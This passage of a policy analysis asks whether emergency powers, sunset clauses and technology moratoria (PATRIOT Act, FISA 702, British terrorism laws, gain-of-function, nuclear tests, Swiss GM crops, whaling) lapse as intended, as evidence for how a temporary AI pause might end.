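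A supporter could reasonably say that El Salvador's emergency has lasted because it works. A critic could reply that a government holding tens of thousands of people without trial can always argue that releasing them would bring the gangs back. President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the constitutional court's judges in 2021, the year before the emergency began, so some of the checks that might have ended it were already gone.

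Many of France's emergency powers outlasted the state of emergency that the government declared on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. Parliament extended the emergency six times. Officials used it for much more than hunting terrorists, and put climate activists under house arrest during a UN summit in Paris. The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group, argues that the emergency became a pretext for suppressing dissent, and that officials used it against Muslims and environmentalists with no established link to crime.

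France's state of emergency expired on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, a new law had written milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could now close places of worship, restrict suspects' movements and, with a judge's approval, search homes. The need for a judge's approval was a real concession, but Parliament later made these powers permanent.

In Hungary, the government's power to rule by decree hardly paused between two emergencies, each prompted by a real event. Viktor Orbán's government ruled by decree for much of the pandemic under what Hungarian law calls a state of danger. In May 2022, shortly before the Covid-19 emergency was due to end, parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country as well, and the government declared one over the war in Ukraine. Parliament extended it about every six months, and it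 was still in force at the start of 2026.

Hungary also illustrates the problem of reverse causation. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid slide towards autocracy to 2010, when Orbán returned to office, a decade before the first Covid-19 decree. The emergencies may have sped up the decline, but they can't have started it.

### Emergencies that ended

After 1945, governments gave up most of their wartime controls, though not always quickly. The United States stopped rationing petrol within a day of Japan's surrender and lifted most price controls by the end of 1946. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Britain released the last people it had detained without trial under wartime regulations, but kept rationing food until 1954 because food and foreign currency were still scarce.

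Britain also kept its wartime identity cards for almost seven years after the war, and the police grew used to asking for them in routine matters. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to an officer who had stopped him. The judges upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime security law in this way. Public irritation and a change of government led to the cards' abolition in 1952.

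Some wartime measures outlasted the war. American employers still deduct income tax from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the Second World War. Withholding took effort to set up, but it made the tax easier to collect, and few people resisted it once they were used to it. Petrol rationing, by contrast, annoyed drivers every week and had no use once there was enough petrol.

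The pandemic led to the largest wave of emergency measures on record. *What Happens to Civic Space After COVID?*, by ICNL, a group that monitors laws on civil society, counted 175 countries that had enacted emergency measures of some kind, apart from formal declarations. Most governments had ended their formal emergencies by 2023. In the United States, Congress voted that year to end the national emergency over Covid-19, and President Joe Biden signed the resolution.

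In Verfassungsblog's *From the War on Terror to Climate Change* (2022), the legal scholar Alan Greene compared pandemic powers with the counterterrorism laws that followed the 2001 attacks. The counterterrorism powers mostly became permanent, while the pandemic powers were much more likely to lapse. Greene suggests that a virus is easier to observe than a secret network, so the public can judge whether the danger has passed. Governments also came to treat terrorism as something to manage indefinitely rather than defeat. A counterterrorism law can fall mainly on a "suspect community", while a lockdown affects everyone, including the voters ministers most need. Some governments were so eager to lift restrictions that they did so before it was safe.

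This comparison shows that the theory that officials keep powers out of fear of blame does not always hold. A new wave of infections was always possible, and voters could have blamed a minister who lifted restrictions too soon, but ministers lifted them anyway because keeping them was so damaging.

The civil rights network Liberties says that many of its member organisations reported in 2022 that their governments had failed to give up Covid-19 powers after the crisis. Greene points to a less visible risk in the many states that never declared an emergency and instead stretched the usual limits on government under ordinary law to allow lockdowns. Because there is no declaration to revoke, a later government may be able to use those wider limits to respond to a danger that is much harder to verify.

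### Why famous cases mislead

Nobody can estimate how often emergency powers persist from a list of well-known cases, because such a list will contain far too many that lasted. Historians and campaigners write about Egypt's thirty-year emergency, but hardly anyone writes about a flood emergency that a provincial government lifts after two weeks.

Even a complete list of the emergencies in force today would overstate the share of emergencies that last for years. Suppose that a group of countries declares ten emergencies every year, of which nine last a month and one lasts twenty years. Only 10% of the emergencies declared are long. After a few decades, though, about twenty long emergencies will be in force on any given day, and on average fewer than one short one, so about 96% of those in force will be long. The figure of more than forty American emergencies has this bias because it leaves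 out those that presidents declared and then ended.

Other ways of counting hide how long emergency powers last. A list of declarations shows that France's emergency ended in 2017 but omits the law that took over its powers. If a researcher counts each renewal as a new declaration, El Salvador's emergency becomes dozens of short ones that all ended on time. Hungary's pandemic emergency also counts as finished unless the researcher notices what replaced it.

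US presidents have declared around ninety emergencies under the 1976 Act, and about half were still in force in 2026. But many of those are only a few years old and may yet end, and most are sanctions programmes, so the figure is a poor forecast for a domestic emergency. In the worldwide dataset of 853 declarations, at most about 13.5% unlawfully ran past their term. The dataset gives no upper limit for the share that governments prolonged lawfully, and a "fair share" of quick recoveries is too vague to provide an estimate.

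Nobody can yet estimate the share of emergency powers, as opposed to declarations, that outlast the need for them. An estimate would require a list of the powers each government acquired, including those in ordinary statutes, and the date each danger ended. Wars that end with a treaty have such a date and epidemics have an approximate one, but terrorism has none. A study limited to dangers with clear endings would probably underestimate how often powers persist, because a clear ending helps opponents force their repeal. The danger that an AI pause is meant to address also has no natural end date, so the quick end of petrol rationing in 1945 is weak evidence that a pause would end on time.

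## Do sunset clauses make laws expire?

A sunset clause gives a law an end date, even when the danger that prompted the law has none. Whether the law then ends depends largely on how hard it is to renew. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass a new Act and the president must sign it. In Britain, a minister can usually renew a counterterrorism power by putting an order before Parliament. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes two procedures for these orders. Under the affirmative procedure, both houses must vote for the order. Under the negative procedure, the order takes effect unless one of them objects.

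Congress can rewrite an expiring law as a condition of renewing it, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject an order as it stands, so a member who wants to keep most of a power and drop the worst of it has no way to vote for that.

Drafters also decide how long each renewal lasts and whether renewals can go on forever. Britain's 2001 power to detain foreign terrorism suspects lasted fifteen months at first and could then be renewed for up to a year at a time, but not beyond November 2006. Ministers would have needed a new Act to keep it longer.

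### The arithmetic of renewal

If a law must be renewed every year and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the law has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten renewals. If each renewal has a 98% chance, the law's chance of surviving all ten rises to about 82%. A law that must be renewed only every five years faces two votes in a decade, so even with a 90% chance of passing each time, it has an 81% chance of lasting that long.

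This calculation gives every law the same odds at every vote, but in practice some renewals are close to certain and others are much less certain. Suppose half of all temporary laws always win renewal and the other half have a 0.8 chance each time. The average chance of renewal at the first vote is still 0.9, but about 55% of the laws survive ten rounds, and nine in ten of the survivors were never at risk. A law that has already passed several renewals is therefore likely to pass the next, even if nobody has grown used to it.

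Whether a law lapses or continues by default matters most in a legislature that rarely passes anything. In a hypothetical legislature so divided that any bill to renew or repeal a law has a 20% chance of passing in a given year, a law that lapses every year unless the legislature renews it has a 20% chance of surviving the first year and less than a 1% chance of surviving three. If the same legislators, with the same opinions, had to repeal the law to end it, those chances would be 80% and 51%.

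*The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025), a student note in the Georgetown Law Journal, gives the example of the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq. In 2021 the US House of Representatives voted 268 to 161 to repeal it, but the Senate never voted on the bill, so the authorisation stayed in force. Had it been about to expire, the 161 members who voted against repeal would have been too few to renew it, whatever the Senate did. Congress repealed it in December 2025.

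Because the president can veto a repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to repeal a power that the president insists on keeping, but either house can let one expire by refusing to renew it. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members are usually enough to block a renewal, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. In 2020 the Senate voted 55 to 45 and the House 227 to 186 to bar the use of force against Iran without Congress's approval, and Donald Trump vetoed the resolution. Lauenroth points out that these majorities would have been large enough to let an authorisation expire.

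Legislators might vote differently if a law were about to lapse, though. Repealing the Iraq authorisation in 2021 would have barely affected the armed forces, since they no longer relied on it as their main authority for anything. Party leaders also make time for renewals when they would not for ordinary bills. Fewer laws lapse than one would expect from a deadlocked legislature.

### Surveillance powers in the United States

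When Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in October 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. One of those two, section 215, let the government demand business records, and the other allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to the next. Congress also gave a new end date to a 2004 "lone wolf" provision, which covered suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to any group.

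Successive Congresses then extended all three provisions, as former congressman Daniel Lungren recounts in *A Congressional Perspective on the PATRIOT Act Extenders*. Just Security, a website on national security law, counts seven renewals of section 215 between 2001 and 2015. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* notes that House members voted seven times in 2011 alone on bills to extend the expiring provisions.

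The renewals changed little until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In June 2015 the provisions lapsed for a day, and Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. Just Security attributes the reform to both the leak and the end date. While the programme was secret, Congress had only renewed the provisions when they were due to expire. Without an end date, according to Lawfare, the argument over the leak would probably have lasted more than two years.

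In March 2020 the three provisions lapsed again. The House and Senate had each passed a renewal bill, but they never agreed on a final text, and Trump threatened a veto. But as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had pointed out, a little-noticed clause kept section 215 available for investigations already open on the expiry date and for new investigations of earlier offences.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a longer record of renewal. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without a warrant for each target. Congress created it in July 2008, five months after a similar temporary law lapsed. Congress renewed it in 2012 without major changes, and in January 2018 and April 2024 with new privacy rules.

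Lauenroth treats the last two renewals as the best evidence for sunset clauses. Before the 2024 vote, the government declassified an unprecedented number of documents to justify keeping the power. Congress then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve FBI searches for Americans' communications, and ended nearly all searches aimed at ordinary crime. The bill passed with 65% of the votes in the House and 64% in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Lauenroth infers that a president could have vetoed the same restrictions if Congress had passed them in a separate bill.

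That inference is weak. The majorities voted for the whole bill, and many of its opponents wanted stricter privacy rules, so a separate privacy bill might have won more votes. The 2024 Act also widened the range of businesses that must help with surveillance. A deadline guarantees a bill, and supporters of a power can use that bill to expand the power.

The 2024 renewal of section 702 ran until April 2026. That month the House passed a three-year extension, but it stalled in the Senate, and short extensions kept the section in force. A procedural vote in the Senate failed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and section 702 expired the next day. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House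 deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, described this as the first lapse, though the section had also expired for a few hours in April 2024.

The opponents had different objections. According to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), a group of Republicans wanted officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, while most Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, the loyalist Trump had made temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Trump then announced that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill.

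Collection continued anyway. The court that oversees the programme had approved it for another year in March, and the agencies took this to mean they could carry on until 17 March 2027. Nobody had tested that interpretation in court. Before the lapse, the Speaker of the House had warned that roughly 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the power. A month after the lapse, Roll Call found little urgency in Congress about restoring the power.

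Section 702 was still expired in late November. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over. The plan was to put the renewal into the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 others asked congressional leaders not to do this. Their worry is reasonable. Congress feels it must pass the defence bill, and a member who wants the surveillance power to stay expired would have to vote against the whole bill. This cancels much of the effect of having the power expire by default.

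### Britain's renewal debates

Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs. The Act let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. It was to last six months. Parliament renewed it, replaced it with similar Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and renewed those every year.

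Labour, then in opposition, voted against renewal for more than a decade from the early 1980s and lost every time. After winning office in 1997, it let the exclusion power lapse but replaced the rest with the Terrorism Act 2000, which has no end date. A law with a 90% chance of passing each renewal would have had only a 7% chance of surviving 25 of them, so the real chance each time must have been much closer to 100%.

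Britain's 2001 law allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. When the House of Lords debated the first renewal in 2003, four members spoke, including the minister who introduced the renewal order. The Act also set up a committee of senior figures to review it, which is more scrutiny than most temporary laws get. In December 2003 the committee urged the government to replace the detention power quickly, but Parliament renewed it again a few months later. The power ended in 2005 only because Britain's highest court had ruled that it breached human rights.

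Its replacement, the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, allowed control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. Thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing it, in 2006. Parliament replaced control orders in 2011 with a milder system that needed renewal every five years. In 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to renew it for another five years. Richard Arkless, a committee member, said he had expected to hear how well the measures had worked but had not been told.

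Members might have stayed away because they knew the government had the votes. The University of Birmingham's account also attributes low attendance to a lack of information and to the rules of debate, which often allow just an hour and a half. In 2009 the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones complained of a "short and incomplete debate" on a power to hold terrorism suspects for 28 days before charging them.

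That power did end in January 2011, with the Conservatives in government and Neville-Jones as security minister. Ministers chose not to ask Parliament for another renewal, and the limit fell back to 14 days. They prepared emergency legislation that could restore the 28-day limit if they ever needed it. Because the 28-day limit was temporary, they did not have to pass a repeal bill, which is the advantage Givens saw in sunset clauses.

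### Laws that did expire

In the summer of 1798 the Federalist party, expecting war with France, passed several security laws in Congress. The Sedition Act made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, and it was due to expire on 3 March 1801, the last day of President John Adams's term. The Federalists lost the election of 1800, tried to extend the Act in their last weeks in power, and narrowly failed. Another of the laws, which let the president deport any foreigner he considered dangerous, had expired in 1800.

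The same Congress passed the Alien Enemies Act without an end date. It lets the president detain or deport citizens of an enemy nation, and Trump used it in 2025 to deport Venezuelans. This Act also had broader support in 1798 and applies only in a war or invasion, so the missing end date is not the only difference. Still, it has remained law for more than two centuries without anyone having to win a vote to keep it.

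The US ban on assault weapons shows that a law can expire even when most people want to keep it. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another gun bill, then defeated the whole bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, and polls found that most Americans supported one. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban ended that September. If the 1994 law had been permanent, its opponents probably could not have repealed it.

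Most of the temporary parts of Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022 under the Act's two-year limit. Until then the Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them, and it voted to keep them by 330 to 24 and then by 484 to 76. Ministers dropped some powers early and extended a few provisions past the limit, including some on video hearings in court. Parliament later put remote hearings into ordinary law. Ministers had ordered England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health Act, which has no end date, so they kept the power to order another.

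The legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov studied how Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has used temporary legislation. He found that most of the temporary laws expired, contrary to a common belief among scholars that they rarely do. His summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, also reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41% in the nineteenth, elected in 2013.

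The study also weakens a common argument for temporary laws, that legislators use them as experiments and learn from the results. Bar-Siman-Tov found a large gap between that theory and what the Knesset did. Whether a legislature lets laws expire is therefore a separate question from how carefully it reviews them.

The finding on expiry is a useful corrective, but it covers temporary laws of every kind. A one-year tax adjustment expires because it is no longer needed, and nobody fights to keep it. By contrast, Israel passed a temporary law in 2003 that restricted Palestinian spouses of citizens from living in the country, which the government defended on security grounds. The Knesset extended it year after year until it lapsed on a 59 to 59 vote in July 2021, then passed it again eight months later.

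### Do end dates make bad laws easier to pass?

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman 2013) argues that sunset clauses help entrench the mistakes they are supposed to correct. Legislators who worry about civil liberties insist on an end date, which helps an excessive law pass. When the date arrives, they don't seriously reconsider the law. They had assumed that the world would look different by then, and they had underestimated how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

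The end date backfires in this way only if it makes the law noticeably easier to pass and renewals are fairly likely to succeed. In an invented example, a permanent law has a 50% chance of passing and would last for the whole of a twenty-year period, so its expected time in force is 10 years. A version that needs renewing every four years has an 80% chance of passing. If each renewal has a 90% chance of succeeding, the expected time in force is about 13 years, and the end date has made things worse. If each has a 60% chance, the expected time is about 7 years, and the end date has helped. The break-even chance is roughly 76%.

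Experiments give some support to both parts of the argument. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, surveyed Jewish Israelis in 2016 about a policy that would let the security service use physical measures when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects. The first of three experiments had 1,206 respondents. The researchers randomly varied how long the policy would last, from six months to permanently, and how long it had already been in place, from not at all to five years. They asked respondents who rejected the policy whether they would accept a shorter version.

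Across the experiments, people were more willing to approve a temporary measure when the researchers presented it as a compromise, and more willing to extend a measure that already existed. The first result doesn't show that people prefer temporary restrictions in general. In the first experiment, asking people who had refused a second time could only add approvals, and some of them may have been worn down rather than reassured. The second result may not be a bias, because respondents heard nothing about whether the existing policy had worked, and some could reasonably have guessed that officials would have dropped a useless one. The respondents also weren't legislators, who have to consider party leaders and voters.

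Politicians use end dates to win votes. Bar-Siman-Tov told the Israeli news site Shomrim, in *The political turmoil*, that governments sometimes use temporary laws to get past disagreements among their ministers. In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) argue that legislators should not use temporary laws just for this purpose.

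Lauenroth replies that Berman has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Congress overreacts after an attack whether or not the law it passes has an end date, and its 2001 authorisation for the use of force had none. Lawmakers thought they had limited that authorisation by aiming it at those responsible for the September 11 attacks, but presidents later invoked it nearly forty times, against groups in countries from Niger to Yemen. An end date is harder to reinterpret than a purpose. Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact* counts ten earlier authorisations of force with end dates, including an 18-month one for Lebanon in 1983.

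The war authorisations show that Congress can overreact without a sunset clause, but they don't show that a sunset clause never changes the outcome of a vote. The PATRIOT Act is stronger evidence against Berman's argument, because the Senate first passed its version by 96 to 1 with no end dates. Her argument fits the assault weapons ban better. The House passed that ban by 216 to 214 in May 1994, and the ten-year limit may well have decided so close a vote. But the ban expired, so it did not become entrenched.

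Berman's argument about renewals was the stronger one when she wrote it. Britain's debates and the American renewals before Snowden's leak fit her account closely. But the later reforms of 2015 and lapses of 2020 and 2026 make it hard to maintain that American counterterrorism sunsets always fail.

### What separates the laws that lapsed

| Law | Who had to agree to renew it | Who opposed renewal | Result |
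|---|---|---|---|
| US Sedition Act, 1801 | Both houses and the president | A party about to take power | Expired |
| US assault weapons ban, 2004 | Both houses and the president | Leaders of the House | Expired |
| PATRIOT Act provisions, 2005–2011 | Both houses and the president | A minority in each house | Renewed or made permanent |
| Remaining PATRIOT Act provisions, 2020 | Both houses and the president | Members of both parties, and in the end the president | Lapsed |
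| Section 702, 2026 | Both houses and the president | Most Democrats and some Republicans | Lapsed, but collection continued |
| British Prevention of Terrorism Acts, 1974–2000 | Ministers and both houses | An opposition party without a majority | Renewed, then mostly made permanent |
| British 28-day detention, 2011 | Ministers and both houses | Ministers | Lapsed |
| Temporary parts of the Coronavirus Act, 2022 | Ministers and both houses | Ministers, for most provisions | Mostly expired |

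The clearest difference is whether opponents could stop a renewal. In the United States, they need the support of only one house of Congress or the president, and the filibuster lets a minority of senators block a renewal. A British government with a Commons majority can usually renew any power it wants, so a power tends to last until ministers lose interest or a court intervenes. A yearly vote in Britain may therefore be a weaker safeguard than a vote every five years in the United States.

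A visible end to the danger helped in 2022, but other measures ended while the danger continued, as with gun crime in 2004 and terrorism in 2011 and 2020. Formal review made less difference than its advocates hope, since Parliament ignored the committee it had set up to examine the 2001 law. The 2013 leak made more difference than the scheduled debates before it.

Legislators may also be more willing to let a power lapse when they can avoid the blame for losing it. In 2020 existing investigations could continue after the lapse, and in 2026 the court's approval of collection still had months to run. This can't be the whole explanation, because the court had also approved another year of collection in April 2024 and Congress still renewed section 702. Opposition to renewal was larger by 2026.

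Much of that new opposition came from a quarrel over who should run the intelligence agencies, which had little to do with whether the surveillance was useful. The assault weapons ban likewise ended without Congress deciding that it had failed. An AI pause with a fixed end date could also lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

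## What became of earlier moratoria on technologies?

Past halts to technologies resemble an AI pause more closely than curfews or surveillance laws do. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, arguing that a temporary AI pause could become indefinite, divided moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that later became indefinite legal bans. He put the halts to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014 in the first group. The second group included bans on above-ground nuclear tests (which three countries suspended in 1958), human cloning, and changes to inherited human genes.

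Some moratoria do not fit this division. The gain-of-function halt lasted more than three years and came back in 2025. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 collapsed before there was a treaty. Some of the longest halts have never become permanent bans, and they last because legislators keep renewing them or nobody has the votes to end them.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues around the world to halt some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. They asked them not to give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and not to put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The halt had no end date and was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had found ways to contain them. The group proposed holding a conference early the next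 year.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most experiments could resume after a seven-month halt. Precautions would increase with the risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would still have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

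The condition for ending the moratorium was vague, but the small group of people who judged whether it had been met wanted to get back to work and expected the technique to transform biology.

Politicians with no such stake in the research took a little longer to end a moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a new laboratory. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments for three months, then extended the halt by another three. It let the work go ahead in February 1977, after a panel of residents had recommended local safety rules.

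The NIH guidelines have lasted far longer than the halt. NIH relaxed them from 1978 as the feared accidents did not happen, but never abolished them. It now wants to replace them with a policy on all biohazards, while removing red tape for low-risk research (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Its table of proposed changes includes naturally occurring agents that cause human disease, whether or not anyone has altered their genes (NIH, 2026).

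### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other agent in ways that may make it deadlier or more contagious, often to learn what nature might produce. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. It planned six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, and aimed to finish in less than a year (U.S. Government, 2014).

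The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. An advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the health department published a framework for reviewing risky projects on 19 December 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The pause continued by default until officials finished their work, so nobody had to vote to prolong it. Some researchers objected from the start. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that the plan was "a knee-jerk reaction". But few laboratories did the research it covered, and officials eased the pressure by letting about half of the roughly twenty affected projects resume early.

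The halt came back under President Trump. A stricter oversight policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, also called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research "at least until" the new policy was complete.

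Officials missed the 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Even then the suspension continued. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research likely to make any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. It requires a review at least every four years but has no end date. Research that only might have such results can get funding if an independent board finds that the ban does not cover it. But the suspension would stay in force until agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up their review procedures.

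NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to write the guidance. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the research as paused. The policy also mentions a 180-day limit, which would run until mid-January 2027.

By then, some of the research will have waited more than twenty months for a task originally set at 120 days, and the rest will have lost federal funding indefinitely. The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) objected that shutting down this research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A halt to this kind of research has therefore ended in both of the ways Barnett described.

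### Nuclear tests

Talks on a nuclear test ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. President Eisenhower had offered to stop American tests for a year from that day, and to extend the halt a year at a time if the talks made progress. Britain stopped too, as did the Soviet Union after two more tests in early November. The halt covered all kinds of tests, but no treaty required it.

At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to test nuclear weapons again, though he promised to give notice first. The United States did not test for another twenty months. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 30 August 1961 by announcing that it would resume testing, and it tested a weapon two days later. It had clearly been preparing for some time, and that October it set off the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the Soviet announcement.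 The following March, President Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was a new agreement, though Barnett treats it as the 1958 moratorium made permanent. In 1962, between the two, countries carried out more nuclear tests than in any other year. The treaty was also narrower than the moratorium, because it banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The superpowers reached it partly because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them.

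The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. A law signed that October suspended testing for nine months, allowed a small number of tests until September 1996, and then banned them unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the suspension, and the United States carried out none of the tests the law allowed. He signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

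India's nuclear tests in May 1998 met the 1992 law's condition for lifting the American test ban, but the United States still didn't test. It has kept up one of the longest halts on record without a binding treaty or, since 1998, a domestic law that forbids testing. Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered tests to resume, but his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions.

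### Germany's three months

In autumn 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's nuclear reactors by an average of twelve years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan, Merkel suspended that extension for three months. The authorities told operators to shut the seven oldest reactors for the same period, and an eighth was already out of service.

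None of the eight reactors covered by Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium ever restarted. On 30 June 2011, the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close them for good and phase out the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

Germany's nuclear moratorium ended roughly on schedule, but a permanent law replaced it. The government followed the advice of an ethics commission, which had recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. Safety findings don't explain the decision, because the government's reactor safety experts had reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been.

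Politics explains more of Germany's nuclear phase-out than the moratorium itself does. A previous government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and many voters had disliked Merkel's reversal of it. Two weeks after the moratorium began, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens. The three-month halt therefore sped up a return to an earlier policy, which makes it weaker evidence that temporary halts become permanent than it first appears.

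### Switzerland's genetically modified crops

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops on 27 November 2005. Parliament has extended it five times, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and the end of 2030. It does not cover field trials or sales of GM food and animal feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the government's biosafety advisers (SECB).

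The moratorium lapses unless both houses vote to keep it, and they have done so by wide margins. In 2025 the lower house voted 153 to 42 for the latest extension. The committee that drafted the bill had wanted the moratorium to end in 2027, but the government asked for 2030, as bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported. Nobody in the upper house voted against the extension, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025).

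The official reason for the extensions has usually been to gain time, but the purpose of that time has changed. The government proposed the first extension to allow time to develop the science, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from GM crops, and Parliament extended the moratorium again a few months later. By 2021 the question was what to do about gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reported in *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021) that the lower house had voted to put gene-edited plants under the moratorium too.

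The Swiss parliament then asked the government to propose rules for gene editing by mid-2024, according to ISAAA's *Swiss Parliament Eases Restriction for Gene Editing* (2022). An alliance of organic farmers and opponents of genetic engineering organised against any loosening, the Genetic Literacy Project's *As Switzerland mulls ending its ban on crop biotechnology* (2024) reported. The European Union acted before Switzerland did. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that exempt some gene-edited plants from the EU's GM laws, as Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) explains.

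Swiss politicians gain little by ending the moratorium on GM crops. Many shoppers distrust GM food, farmers can advertise their food as GM-free, and few of the GM crops on the market would suit small Alpine farms. Syngenta, a large seed company based in Basel, can sell its GM seeds abroad.

### Commercial whaling

The moratorium on commercial whaling is the clearest example of a missed review date, although whaling is more an old industry than a new technology. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted to reduce commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The same decision required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider other limits.

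The commission needed three-quarters of the votes to adopt the zero limits, which stay in force unless three-quarters vote to change them. A minority of just over a quarter can therefore keep the moratorium in place indefinitely.

The commission's scientists produced a method for setting catch limits that would protect whale stocks. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. Members accepted the method the next year but would not use it until they had also agreed on inspections, which they never did. By then many governments opposed commercial whaling however healthy the stocks were. In 2018 a majority of members declared that commercial whaling was no longer necessary.

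Governments that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission and rejoined with a reservation. Japan hunted under scientific research permits until it left in 2019. All three still hunt whales (Kämmerer, 2026, *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*). In the latest attempt to reopen the question of commercial whaling, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a draft resolution, but it was withdrawn on the last day of the commission's meeting in autumn 2026 (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

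### The cases together

| Halt | Stated term | What was supposed to end it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Most work resumed after 7 months, under rules that remain |
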